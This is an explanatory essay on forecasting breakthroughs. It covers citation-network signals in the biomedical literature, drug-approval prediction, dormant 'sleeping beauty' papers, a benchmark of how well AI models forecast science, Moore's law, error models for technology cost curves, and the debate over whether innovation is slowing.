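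The events of 2026 gave a little warning of what followed. The unit-distance result came less than five months before the October release. That release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's conjecture, and Alpöge announced his proof of the full hypothesis 45 days later. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime. Rising AI scores on mathematics tests might have given earlier warning, but only to someone who knew how test scores relate to success on open problems.

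Finding proofs faster does not necessarily mean understanding them faster. Alpöge says he does not yet fully understand the Riemann proof, and Adamczewski and Bloom say mathematicians have only begun to work out the ideas in the Erdős solutions. Similarly, faster laboratory work may not shorten the years of trials that a new drug needs. A proof that nobody understands can still settle every theorem that assumed the conjecture was true, but new methods for other problems may have to wait until people or other AI systems can explain why the proof works.

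## Early signs of breakthroughs in the biomedical literature

PubMed indexes biomedical research that came to nothing as well as research that won Nobel Prizes, so investigators can use it to count false alarms, which tracing back from known breakthroughs leaves out. Davis, Busse and colleagues (2025) used this record in *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research*, a preprint released before peer review, to make the strongest recent claim that a usable lead time exists. They describe a citation pattern that identifies a topic up to twelve years before its breakthrough.

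### How the method works

Davis and colleagues linked two papers when later papers cited both. Scientists tend to cite related work together, so papers on the same subject form densely linked groups. Townson (2026) says in *Mirror mirror on the wall, what is the fairest funding call?* that the network contains 17.2 million papers. Willis, a former NIH official and a co-author of the preprint, says in *Making Our Own Luck* that these fall into roughly 50,000 topics.

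A computer program sorts the papers into topics. According to Ecosyste.ms' *predictivebreakthroughs*, a catalogue entry for the group's code, the program drops weak links between papers and then applies a version of Markov clustering. This technique models random walks from paper to paper along the links, which usually stay inside a dense group for a long time. The program repeatedly strengthens the likelier routes and weakens the others until separate groups remain. One setting controls how finely it divides the literature, so the topics partly depend on the researchers' choice.

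To keep later knowledge out of the forecast, Davis and colleagues then rebuilt the map for every year from 1981 to 2017, using only papers published by that year. They matched each year's topics with those of the year before to follow topics as they grew, split or merged.

They then chose 21 breakthroughs that had won major prizes, such as a Nobel or a Lasker Award (a leading American prize for medical research), and examined those topics in the years before each breakthrough. They used logistic regression, which combines several measurements into one probability, to find what set these topics apart.

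The best single sign that a topic would lead to a breakthrough was the share of its papers that were new. If a topic's literature grows by 10% a year, about 9% of its papers are less than a year old, but if the literature doubles in a year, half of them are. Topics that led to breakthroughs also drew in more papers from other topics, often by merging with them. They also contained influential papers, which other scientists cited more than usual for work of that age and field.

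Willis thinks this pattern appears because a foundational advance, or something like one, persuades scientists to change direction and risk their careers on the new idea by publishing on it. Journal prestige would have been a poor substitute for these measurements, since Townson reports that 135 comparison topics had appeared in journals with higher average citation rates than the breakthrough topics.

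### Eighteen signals from the 1990s

The signal appeared an average of five years before the breakthrough, and NIH's *Historical Predicted Breakthroughs* gives a window of two to twelve years. Under a constant hazard with a mean wait of five years, about a third of breakthroughs would arrive within two years and 9% would take more than twelve. If nearly all cases fall within NIH's window, the lead times are more regular than a constant hazard would produce. A funder would still have to plan for a wait of two to twelve years.

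To test the model, Davis and colleagues looked for every signal between 1994 and 1997 and found 18. Willis traces 17 of them to a breakthrough, including super-resolution microscopy, the directed evolution of enzymes and the sequencing of the human genome. The exception was the COX-2 inhibitors Vioxx and Celebrex, which are painkillers. Five years after the FDA approved Vioxx, researchers linked it to serious heart problems and its maker withdrew it. Celebrex is still on sale, so whether the one known false positive really was false depends partly on how a breakthrough is defined.

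Townson and Willis describe the prizes differently. Townson reports that all but two of the 18 topics have won a major award, and that one of those two may yet win one. Willis's 17 breakthroughs include surveys that measure the quality of life of people with HIV, for which Willis and colleagues found no significant recognition, and a less invasive repair for abdominal aortic aneurysms, which earned a 2017 award from the American College of Surgeons. The two accounts are consistent if that award counts as major. Fewer breakthroughs would qualify under the standard Willis describes for the training cases, which counts only Nobel and Lasker prizes.

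A rate of 17 in 18 would largely solve the problem of false alarms outnumbering hits, but 18 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to almost 100%, or from 65% to 99% if only 16 count as successes. The test is also fair only if none of the 18 was among the 21 breakthroughs used for training.

How impressive the result is also depends on how often assessors would have credited other busy topics with a breakthrough. A subject that attracts thousands of scientists usually produces something that could be called one. The chance of 17 or more successes in 18 would be less than one in 10,000 if assessors would have credited half of all comparably busy topics, but about 45% if they would have credited 90%. The best check would be to have assessors judge flagged and unflagged topics without knowing which were which.

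Missed breakthroughs are harder to count. Willis accepts that the model may not catch every breakthrough, and that their rarity makes its accuracy difficult to estimate. The model found 57% of them if the literature of 1994–1997 held the early stages of 30 breakthroughs, but 17% if it held 100. Measuring the actual share would require an independently compiled list of breakthroughs, and prize lists are incomplete because committees can take decades to recognise a discovery.

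Davis and colleagues also ran the model on 2014–2017, but the results are not yet complete. In replies to readers published by the Good Science Project, Willis counts a 2016 signal for optical coherence tomography angiography, a way of imaging blood vessels in the eye, as an early success, citing a 2023 Lasker Award. But that award honoured the invention of optical coherence tomography itself, which its inventors had published in 1991, so it is weak evidence that the 2016 signal predicted a breakthrough.

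### Before the discovery or after it?

The lead time for leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, depends heavily on the date chosen for the breakthrough. Around 1950, scientists noticed a strain of mice with inherited obesity. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues identified the gene responsible in 1994, and in 1995 three papers showed that its product was a hormone controlling body weight. The model's signal appears in data from 1996.

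| Event | Year | Time from the 1996 signal |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of the gene | 1994 | 2 years before |
| Evidence that its product is a hormone | 1995 | 1 year before |
| Lasker Award | 2010 | 14 years after |
| FDA approval of a leptin drug | 2014 | 18 years after |

The signal came two years after the discovery but 14 years before the prize. The directed evolution of enzymes has a similar history. Frances Arnold carried out the first such experiment in 1993, before the test period began, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2018.

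A rush of scientists into a topic suggests that a breakthrough has already begun to change the field. Willis's explanation that a foundational advance attracts these scientists supports this reading. The method is probably better at recognising breakthroughs early than at predicting them. Early recognition is still valuable, since Willis reports that the signal can appear up to 30 years before a major prize.

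The pattern also seems fairly stable. Willis reports four or five signals a year, with no apparent change over two decades, and found that signals built up in the same way in both test periods. The number of papers added to PubMed each year more than doubled in that time, so the method appears to work despite a moderate rise in publishing. A sharper rise could cause more problems, because it would increase the share of new papers in every topic, including those where nothing important was happening. If breakthroughs also began to follow their signals more quickly, the average lead time could fall below the four or five years of a typical NIH research grant.

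### Gaming the signal and testing its value

Any measure used to allocate funding gives scientists a reason to manipulate it. Willis replied that the mathematics makes it difficult for researchers to trigger the signal with their own "votes", and that people should check the results by other means. This is a reasonable defence against a small group that cites its own work.

It does less to prevent distortion by funders. If an agency announces that a topic is promising, scientists will move into it, and the resulting papers will look like confirmation. In an article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2017), Aaron Clauset, who studies how science works, warns about such feedback loops and argues that reinvesting in subjects that succeeded before can crowd out less celebrated work. A reader of Willis's essay objected that well-funded fields can produce a burst of papers more easily than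 poorly funded ones.

Willis agrees that funders should not spend all their money on flagged topics, because new fields grow out of existing ones. Willis also concedes that a false alarm from the signal could have led a funder to waste money on COX-2 inhibitors, but points out that expert opinion at the time would have led to the same mistake.

Willis proposes a randomized trial to test whether acting on the signal helps. A funder would identify about 30 topics that showed the signal between 2018 and 2023, choose half at random, and support them for ten years. This would cost about $20 million per topic per year, or $300 million a year in total. The funder would compare the number and speed of breakthroughs in the two groups after five years and again after ten.

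The claimed success rate would make the trial hard to interpret. If 17 in 18 flagged topics succeed without special support, about 14 of the 15 unsupported topics will succeed, so extra money could hardly raise the rate. The trial could still show that money speeds up breakthroughs, but if lead times have a standard deviation of three years, with 15 topics per group it could reliably detect only a gain of about three years or more, which is over half the average lead. More recent signals would make a better test, because by 2027 signals from 2018 to 2022 would be at least five years old and many of the breakthroughs might already have happened.

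### The companion study of drug approvals

In *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research*, Arabi and Hutchins (2026) applied a similar method to a more clearly defined event, FDA approval of a drug. Hutchins also co-authored the breakthrough preprint. They grouped papers into topics by direct citation and counted a topic as successful if it later included a report of a trial that the FDA had treated as pivotal. Recent growth again predicted success, as did a larger share of clinical papers and of reviews and editorials.

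Their best model achieved an F1 score of 0.84. This score combines precision, the share of flagged topics that succeed, with recall, the share of successful topics that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a sample contains 100 successful topics and 100 others. A model that flags 84 of the successful topics and 16 of the others has a precision of 84%, a recall of 84% and an F1 score of 0.84.

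Arabi and Hutchins obtained their score from a sample with equal numbers of successful and other topics, but successes are rare in the full literature. If 500 of 50,000 topics eventually led to a drug, the model, with the same error rates, would flag 420 of them and 7,920 others. Its precision would be 5% and its F1 score about 0.10.

In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) used data from the two years after a paper's publication to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite it. Their predictions were 84% accurate, but the F1 score was only 0.56. The two scores can differ this much because a model can be accurate about a rare outcome mainly by correctly predicting that it won't happen, and F1 does not count those predictions.

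Arabi and Hutchins traced the research topics behind 99 approved drugs back through earlier years. The model flagged about 80% of them before approval and 65% at least eight years before. The most common lead was ten years. Drugs approved in the early 2010s typically took eight years from first human trial to approval, so a signal ten years ahead would usually come before any human testing. For 29 drugs with a known start date for a pivotal phase 2 trial, the signal came before the trial in 86% of cases. The burst of new papers thus comes earlier than the maturity that McNamee and Ledley linked to approval, which comes once growth has slowed.

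But these percentages come from backward tracing, so they don't show how often a warning leads to an approved drug. Dating each lead from the first signal also gives the model many chances to be right by accident. If an ordinary topic had a 5% chance of accidentally crossing the threshold each year, 54% of such topics would cross it at least once in 15 years. Accident cannot fully explain the results, because scores usually stayed high after rising, and randomly chosen topics scored much lower.

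The results were less encouraging when Arabi and Hutchins tested the model on 21 drugs that had looked promising in phase 2 trials but failed after phase 3. The model had flagged the topics behind 13 of them (62%), on average seven years before the failure, compared with 82% for the approved drugs. They report no significant difference (p = 0.55), but Fisher's exact test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.08. The signal may therefore be somewhat more common before successes, but 21 failures are too few to be confident.

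Arabi and Hutchins conclude that the model identifies promising lines of research, not the specific drugs that will succeed. Iniparib, for example, failed, but olaparib and niraparib, which they place in the same class, later succeeded. The model could usually identify the disease a future drug would treat but not the drug itself.

How much these errors matter depends on the funder. A public agency that supports research across a disease can tolerate a failed drug if another from the same topic succeeds, but a company that has bought the rights to a single compound cannot. For the agency, missed topics may do more harm, because moving all its money to flagged research would end support for the work behind the roughly 20% of drugs with no signal before approval. Even a correct signal may not help much if other funders have already noticed the same rush of scientists.

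Arabi and Hutchins have made predictions that others can check. Using citation data up to 2025, they listed 43 topics that had scored above a strict threshold three years in a row, keeping only the highest-scoring topic for each disease term. Because the typical lead time is ten years, the predictions can't be judged fairly until the mid-2030s.

### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

Willis introduces the method with the story of Katalin Karikó, who struggled for years to win grants for her mRNA research. A signal that depends on attention from many other scientists could not have helped her before they took an interest. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) studies an extreme form of this problem: papers that go almost uncited for years and then suddenly attract attention. Its model case is Gregor Mendel's work on inheritance in plants, which other scientists took 34 years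 to catch up with.

Van Raan defined "sleeping beauties" by how long they slept, how few citations they received in that time, and how many they received in the four years after waking. According to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*, about 0.01% of the papers published in a year met his thresholds. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) restates his earlier finding that the probability of waking falls as a power law with the length of the sleep, so each doubling of the sleep divides the probability by the same factor. If that factor were four, waking after 40 years would be one-sixteenth as likely as waking after ten.

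In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) avoided fixed thresholds. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, then added up how far each year's count fell below the line. For a paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the eleventh, the line rises by two citations a year and the gaps total 90. A paper whose citations rise by the same number each year scores zero.

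With this measure, Ke and colleagues found a continuous range from ordinary papers to extreme sleepers. Indiana University, where they worked, says they found no way to predict when interest would return. Filippo Radicchi, one of the team, told Nature (2015) that a ten-year-old paper without citations would probably never receive any. Burrell (2005) argued in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?* that if citations arrive at random, a few papers will sleep and wake by chance.

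Sleeping papers may help explain why the lead times of Davis and colleagues look fairly regular. Davis and colleagues start measuring only after many scientists have noticed a subject, so their lead times leave out the years of neglect, which vary most. Similarly, the wait that began with the discovery of fission was more predictable than the one that began with Szilard's first idea of a chain reaction. For the same reason, the method cannot identify an important result while it is still being ignored.

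Models that use the text of papers as well as citation counts might identify neglected work sooner. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* compares the two approaches for predicting which of 43.3 million papers from 1990 to 2019 would appear in patents, guidelines or policy documents. Citations were only moderately useful. Models that also used titles and abstracts ranked a randomly chosen successful paper above an unsuccessful one more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But appearing in a patent or policy document is a much less demanding standard than being a breakthrough.

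### Asking AI systems what will happen next

Large language models are trained on much of the scientific literature, so they might be able to forecast advances without a special map of citations. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), using a set of questions called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines and dated each by its first public appearance. Most came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* or from widely read AI papers, and some were new records on AI tests.

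Wu and colleagues turned the events into 17,429 questions. In some, the model predicts whether a result will appear by a given date, and in others it predicts when the result will appear. In the rest, it chooses which of four approaches will succeed or proposes one of its own. Wu and colleagues tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and focused on events after each model's training data ended. All six models are older than the systems that solved the Erdős problems.

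The models were fairly good at choosing an approach. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But they scored between 45% and 53% at predicting whether an advance would occur, no better than a coin toss. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Accuracy was low in every field, from 46.4% in materials science to 51.6% in medicine.

These yes-or-no questions are a narrow test of forecasting. Wu and colleagues created many of the false cases by altering real findings. For example, they paired a true result about opioids with a false version in which the pain relief did not improve. A forecaster can expect progress on safer opioids and still be unable to guess which version a paper will report. GPT-5.4 also did hardly any better on events from before its training data ended, so the questions seem to be hard for reasons other than having to predict the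 future. Davis and colleagues' model has an easier task, because it only has to identify a promising topic among thousands.

On timing, all six models tended to predict dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues scored each prediction as e^(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the error in months, so an exact answer scores 1 and a miss of seven months scores about 0.5. The averages differed widely by field:

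| Field | Average score across models | Error that would earn this score every time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.481 | 7 months |
| Medicine | 0.286 | 13 months |
| Biology | 0.272 | 13 months |
| Physics | 0.236 | 14 months |
| Chemistry | 0.198 | 16 months |

The choice of events probably partly explains the late dates, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a bias in the models. Every event in the set had happened by March 2026, so slower advances were excluded. Suppose advances of some kind follow a constant hazard with a mean wait of 24 months, and a study includes only those that arrive in the first seven months. Their average wait would be about three months. A forecaster who correctly gave the median of all the waits, about 17 months, would appear more than a year late.

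Always guessing the average date of the events after a model's training cutoff was more accurate on timing than any of the models. This comparison is too harsh on the models, because nobody could have known that average in advance. For GPT-5.4, the events after the cutoff spanned only about seven months, so a guess near the middle could not be far wrong.

One question was about an event that had not yet happened, so the event could not have been chosen in hindsight. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents use computers, was 79.6%. Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83%. A new model passed that level in May, earlier than any of the forecasting models had predicted. This supports the claim that the models' predicted dates are too late, but it is a single case in a fast-moving field.

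People forecast better than GPT-4o when both had the same evidence. On 100 AI-related events, people correctly judged whether an advance would occur 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and scored 0.65 on timing, compared with 0.54. Wu and colleagues recruited the participants after many of the events had happened and told them to skip any they recognised, but half-remembered news may still have helped them. The comparison covered only AI, the field in which the models' timing was best, so it gives little idea of how well people would forecast advances in medicine or biology.

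## Moore's law and other curves of steady improvement

For some technologies, forecasters can measure progress continuously and extend the curve, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. They can use the curve to estimate when a technology will reach a given cost or level of performance, but not when researchers will make the discoveries needed along the way or when people will find uses for the result. Forecasters can trust the estimate further into the future when the rate of improvement is steadier and when they notice changes in it sooner.

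### Moore's two forecasts

The best-known curve of this kind concerns integrated circuits, or chips, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of packaging it, but also makes a defect more likely to ruin the whole chip, so at any time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore (1965), then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at 50 in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* and noted that it had roughly doubled each year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975, but called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain".

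According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, the number of components on a chip had doubled annually for only about four years when Moore made his forecast, and it doubled nine times in the next ten years. Moore had predicted ten doublings, so his figure for 1975 was about twice the actual number, but chips reached that figure only about a year later.

Moore also wrote that chips would lead to home computers and portable communications equipment, but he gave no dates. The Altair 8800, the first home computer to sell in the thousands, came out in 1975 with a processor of roughly 5,000 transistors. Someone who knew the curve perfectly would not have known from it that 5,000 transistors were enough for a home computer, or that anyone would want to buy one.

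By 1975 Moore had co-founded Intel. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth since 1959 into its causes:

| Cause | Growth in components per chip | Equivalent doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | No change in the trend |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 | No slowing in the near future |
| "Cleverness" in circuit and device design | About 100-fold | 6.6 | At most another fourfold |

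Cleverness mostly meant leaving less of the chip's surface unused, and the newest memory designs had little unused surface left. The other two causes alone had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components would double about every two years instead of every year.

Moore forecast a change in the doubling rate before it was clear in the data, which nobody could have done by extending the curve. Ten more annual doublings would have meant tens of millions of components per chip by 1985. Moore expected several million, and the one-megabit memory chips of the mid-1980s had about two million. Part of his revision came from a change in what he counted. The Computer History Museum notes that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were somewhat less dense than memory chips.

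The museum calls the prediction a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because chipmakers adopted it as a target. Making a new generation of chips requires new lenses, chemicals and test equipment from many companies, and a company that is ready two years before the others gains little. From the early 1990s the American industry published a shared roadmap, which became international by the end of the decade. It listed what each part of the process had to achieve by a given year and marked the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. The accuracy of Moore's law is weaker evidence that technology is predictable than it seems, because thousands of engineers were working to make the forecast come true.

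The pace eventually slowed despite this coordination. Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that the company's new generations were arriving about two and a half years apart. Doubling at that interval gives 16-fold growth over ten years, compared with 32-fold for doubling every two years. Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog, describes each doubling as increasingly expensive and difficult. The industry associations issued the last edition of the international roadmap in 2016.

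### How forecast errors grow with the horizon

Moore's law is one famous success, so it can't show how well such curves usually work. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the same method on the costs of many technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The logarithm turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. The shocks accumulate, so an upward shock in one year leaves every later cost higher than it would have been.

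To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes, multiplies the average by τ, and adds the result to today's log cost. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** The cost receives one new shock each year. The variances of independent shocks add up, so τ years of them contribute τσ².
- **A wrong estimate of the trend.** An average of *m* changes has a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster multiplies that average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ², so this contributes τ²σ²/m.

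Past and future shocks are independent, so the variance of the forecast error is the sum:

σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of past changes, future shocks and uncertainty about the trend contribute equally to the error in a ten-year forecast. Beyond ten years, uncertainty about the trend contributes more. A longer record reduces that uncertainty but not the error from future shocks.

For solar modules, σ = 0.15. With *m* = 10, the error of a five-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √7.5 ≈ 0.41, so the real cost will usually be within a factor of 1.5 of the forecast. If σ were twice as large, the error would reach the same size when τ + τ²/10 = 7.5/4, which is after about 1.6 years. Doubling the noise therefore cuts the usable horizon by about two-thirds.

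Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources, household appliances and DNA sequencing. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53. For each one, they forecast every later year in the record from every possible starting year, using only the five most recent yearly changes at that point. This gave 8,212 possible forecasts, and they tested the 6,391 that were for no more than 20 years ahead.

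The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. In the best-fitting version of their model, each shock moves the log cost by its full amount in one year and by another 63% in the next. The variance of a single year's change is then 1 + 0.63² ≈ 1.40 times the shock's variance, but over a long period each year adds (1 + 0.63)² ≈ 2.66 times the shock's variance. The second figure is 1.9 times the first, close to the factor of two they observed.

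Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they tried in the main comparison. If rates of improvement often changed abruptly, old data would have made the forecasts worse. Breaks in trend did occur, but Farmer and Lafond judge them too small and too rare to make the method fail.

The choice of technologies probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond kept those that had improved over the whole record, including the years used to test the forecasts. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s could easily have expected nuclear power to get cheaper and solar cells to remain a curiosity.

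### Are faster technologies harder to forecast?

Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier. A straight line relating σ to the speed of improvement accounted for 87% of the variation in σ. The last column below shows the results of the simple formula with ten past changes.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Noise (σ) | Years until the typical error reaches a factor of 1.5 |
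|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | About 60 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 1.4 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 0.2 |

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect beforehand that technologies that improve faster would also have more noise. They suggest that investors may accept more risk in return for faster progress, or that fast improvement may magnify fluctuations. A few very fast-improving technologies strongly influence the straight-line fit. A fit on logarithmic scales reduces their influence and accounts for 73% of the variation. By that fit, a technology that improves twice as fast has about 65% more noise.

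These comparisons are between technologies, so they don't show that a single technology becomes noisier when it speeds up. Some increase in noise still seems likely. If the same changes happened twice as fast, each year would contain twice as many shocks and σ would rise by a factor of √2. A five-year horizon would then fall to 2.9 years. It would fall to 2.3 years if σ instead rose by 65%, and to 1.6 years if σ doubled.

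The date when a technology will reach a given cost can be easier to forecast if the technology improves quickly. Dividing the error in log cost by the yearly improvement gives the error in years. For a forecast ten years ahead, the typical error in the date is about seven years for solar modules and two for transistors. Transistor costs were noisier, but they fell so fast that even a large error in cost meant a small error in the date.

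Farmer and Lafond's forecast of solar module costs has a wide range of uncertainty. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and costs had been falling by about 10% a year. Using 33 past changes and allowing for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, they forecast a median of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, compared with about 1% without the allowance for shocks that carry over.

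They also estimated when solar modules would undercut a rival that starts at a third of the price and doesn't get cheaper. The median forecast is about 11 years. But their formula gives only a 72% chance that solar would be cheaper after 17 years, even if the rival's price stayed constant. An electricity company could use that probability to compare investments, but it couldn't safely close a power station on the median date.

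### Cost curves compared with expert opinion

*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Meng and colleagues (2021) found that models based on past data had forecast the costs of energy technologies better than experts had, even though experts know about work that has not yet affected costs. Farmer and Lafond give an older example in which forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They still recommend using both methods, because experts may know something that a short record does not show.

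The models in Meng's comparison used experience curves, which relate cost to the amount produced instead of to time. Under Wright's law, the usual version, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Suppose each doubling cuts cost by 20% and takes three years. Cost then falls by 20% every three years, as a curve based on time would show. If each doubling begins to take 18 months, cost falls by 36% in three years. A forecaster who tracks production can see a reason for the faster fall before it is clear in the cost data.

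This advantage depends on choosing the right production figures. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 analysis of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that forecasts could differ substantially even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, depending on assumptions such as whether a factory in one region learns from production in another. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison by Nagy and colleagues in which Wright's law and curves based on time were about equally accurate.

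A new technology has not been produced enough to fit an experience curve. To get around this, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology was and how much each installation needed customising, then used the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. This is promising, but wide ranges easily overlap with actual costs. It also makes sense to ask experts about what they can observe, such as a machine's design, instead of its price in 20 years.

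### What a change of rate does to a forecast

When innovation speeds up, the effect on a forecast depends on whether the forecaster knows about it and how quickly the user can respond.

A speed-up that everyone knows about, and that affects every step equally, brings the predicted date closer without making the forecast less reliable. If a product becomes practical after five more doublings in performance, it is ten years away at two years per doubling and five years away at one. But few speed-ups affect every step equally. Faster laboratory work, for example, brings forward the start of a drug's clinical trials without shortening them.

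Forecasters who don't notice that progress has sped up will predict milestones too late. Suppose a measure that used to double every seven months begins to double every four, roughly the change researchers have reported for one measure of AI capability. After a year it has grown by a factor of 2^(12/4) = 8, but a forecaster using the old rate expects 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3. The forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.4 after one year and about 6 after two. The forecaster also expects the eightfold level after 21 months, nine months too late.

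The noisier the data, the longer such a mistake can last. Suppose the yearly fall in the log cost of solar modules doubled from 0.10 to 0.20. With σ = 0.15, it would take (2 × 0.15/0.10)² = 9 years of new data for the difference to reach twice its standard error. For transistors, a doubling from 0.50 to 1.00 would reach that threshold after about one year. These figures assume that the old rate is known exactly and that shocks do not carry over from one year to the next, so real forecasters would need longer.

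Forecasters can react sooner by averaging fewer years, but they will then mistake more random variation for a change in trend. With a ten-year average, half the data still come from the old rate five years after a change. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records worked better, which supports averaging over more years, at least for the technologies they studied. Their finding would be a poor guide in a period when rates were changing more often than in the past.

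Even a perfect forecast can become useless if the user's response time stays the same. If a precursor comes ten years before a breakthrough and the response takes six, the usable warning is four years. If progress doubles in speed, the lead time falls to five years and the usable warning to minus one. In general, a speed-up by a factor of *k* leaves a usable warning of

10/k − 6 years,

which reaches zero when *k* is about 1.7. Beyond that point, better forecasting can't help, and planners have to find an earlier precursor or a faster response. A military planner whose procurement takes 10 to 20 years has more to gain from shortening it than from improving the estimate of a breakthrough's date.

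A slowdown reverses each of these effects. The table uses the example of a target ten years away at the current rate and a response that takes six years.

| | Rate doubles | Rate stays the same | Rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wait | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Forecast by someone who misses the change | 5 years too late | Correct | 10 years too early |
| Usable warning | −1 year | 4 years | 14 years |

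A slowdown gives planners more time, but those who don't notice it may waste money on factories or defences that stand idle for a decade and are out of date by the time they are needed. In the earlier example, if the doubling time lengthened from four months to seven, a one-year forecast based on the old rate would be 2.4 times too high.

Forecasters can't correct for this by always adjusting their predictions in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond found some sign that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. *Clean technology cost projections*, however, describes many published projections as too pessimistic about fast-improving technologies such as solar power and batteries.

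### Is innovation slowing down overall?

Economists and researchers who study science disagree about whether innovation as a whole is slowing, partly because they measure different things. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology or an economy divided by the number of researchers working on it, and found it falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline for semiconductors as about 6.8% a year, which would halve research productivity roughly every ten years.

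Bloom and colleagues argue that chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate because large increases in research effort made up for falling research productivity. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. If their number had stopped growing, and progress is proportional to it, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last, and the doubling time would have risen from two years to about three and a half within a decade. A forecaster who also tracked research budgets could have seen the risk of a slowdown while the doubling time was still steady.

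Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that constant exponential growth is a strange standard for measuring difficulty. After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as the original. The next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so it isn't surprising that it takes a few dozen times as many researchers. This is a reasonable criticism of the word "harder", but it doesn't affect the forecast, because the exponential curve can continue only if someone pays for the extra researchers.

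The other main claim of a slowdown comes from citations. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Michael Park and colleagues analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Nature* in 2023 and concluded that both had become much less "disruptive" since the 1950s. They used the CD index, which looks at whether later work that cites a paper also cites the paper's own references. Over the five years after publication,

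CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means that later authors cited the paper and ignored everything it had built on, and a score of −1 means that they always cited the earlier work as well.

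An early version of the study, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), reported that the decline was steepest in the earlier years and that for patents it began to level off between 2000 and 2005. It also found that the words in paper and patent titles became less varied. Most of the later criticism does not apply to this evidence because it does not depend on citations, but a narrower vocabulary is only an indirect sign of less original work.

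Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the decline to database entries that list no references. For such an entry, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with that score from the original graphs. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents. They also checked 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

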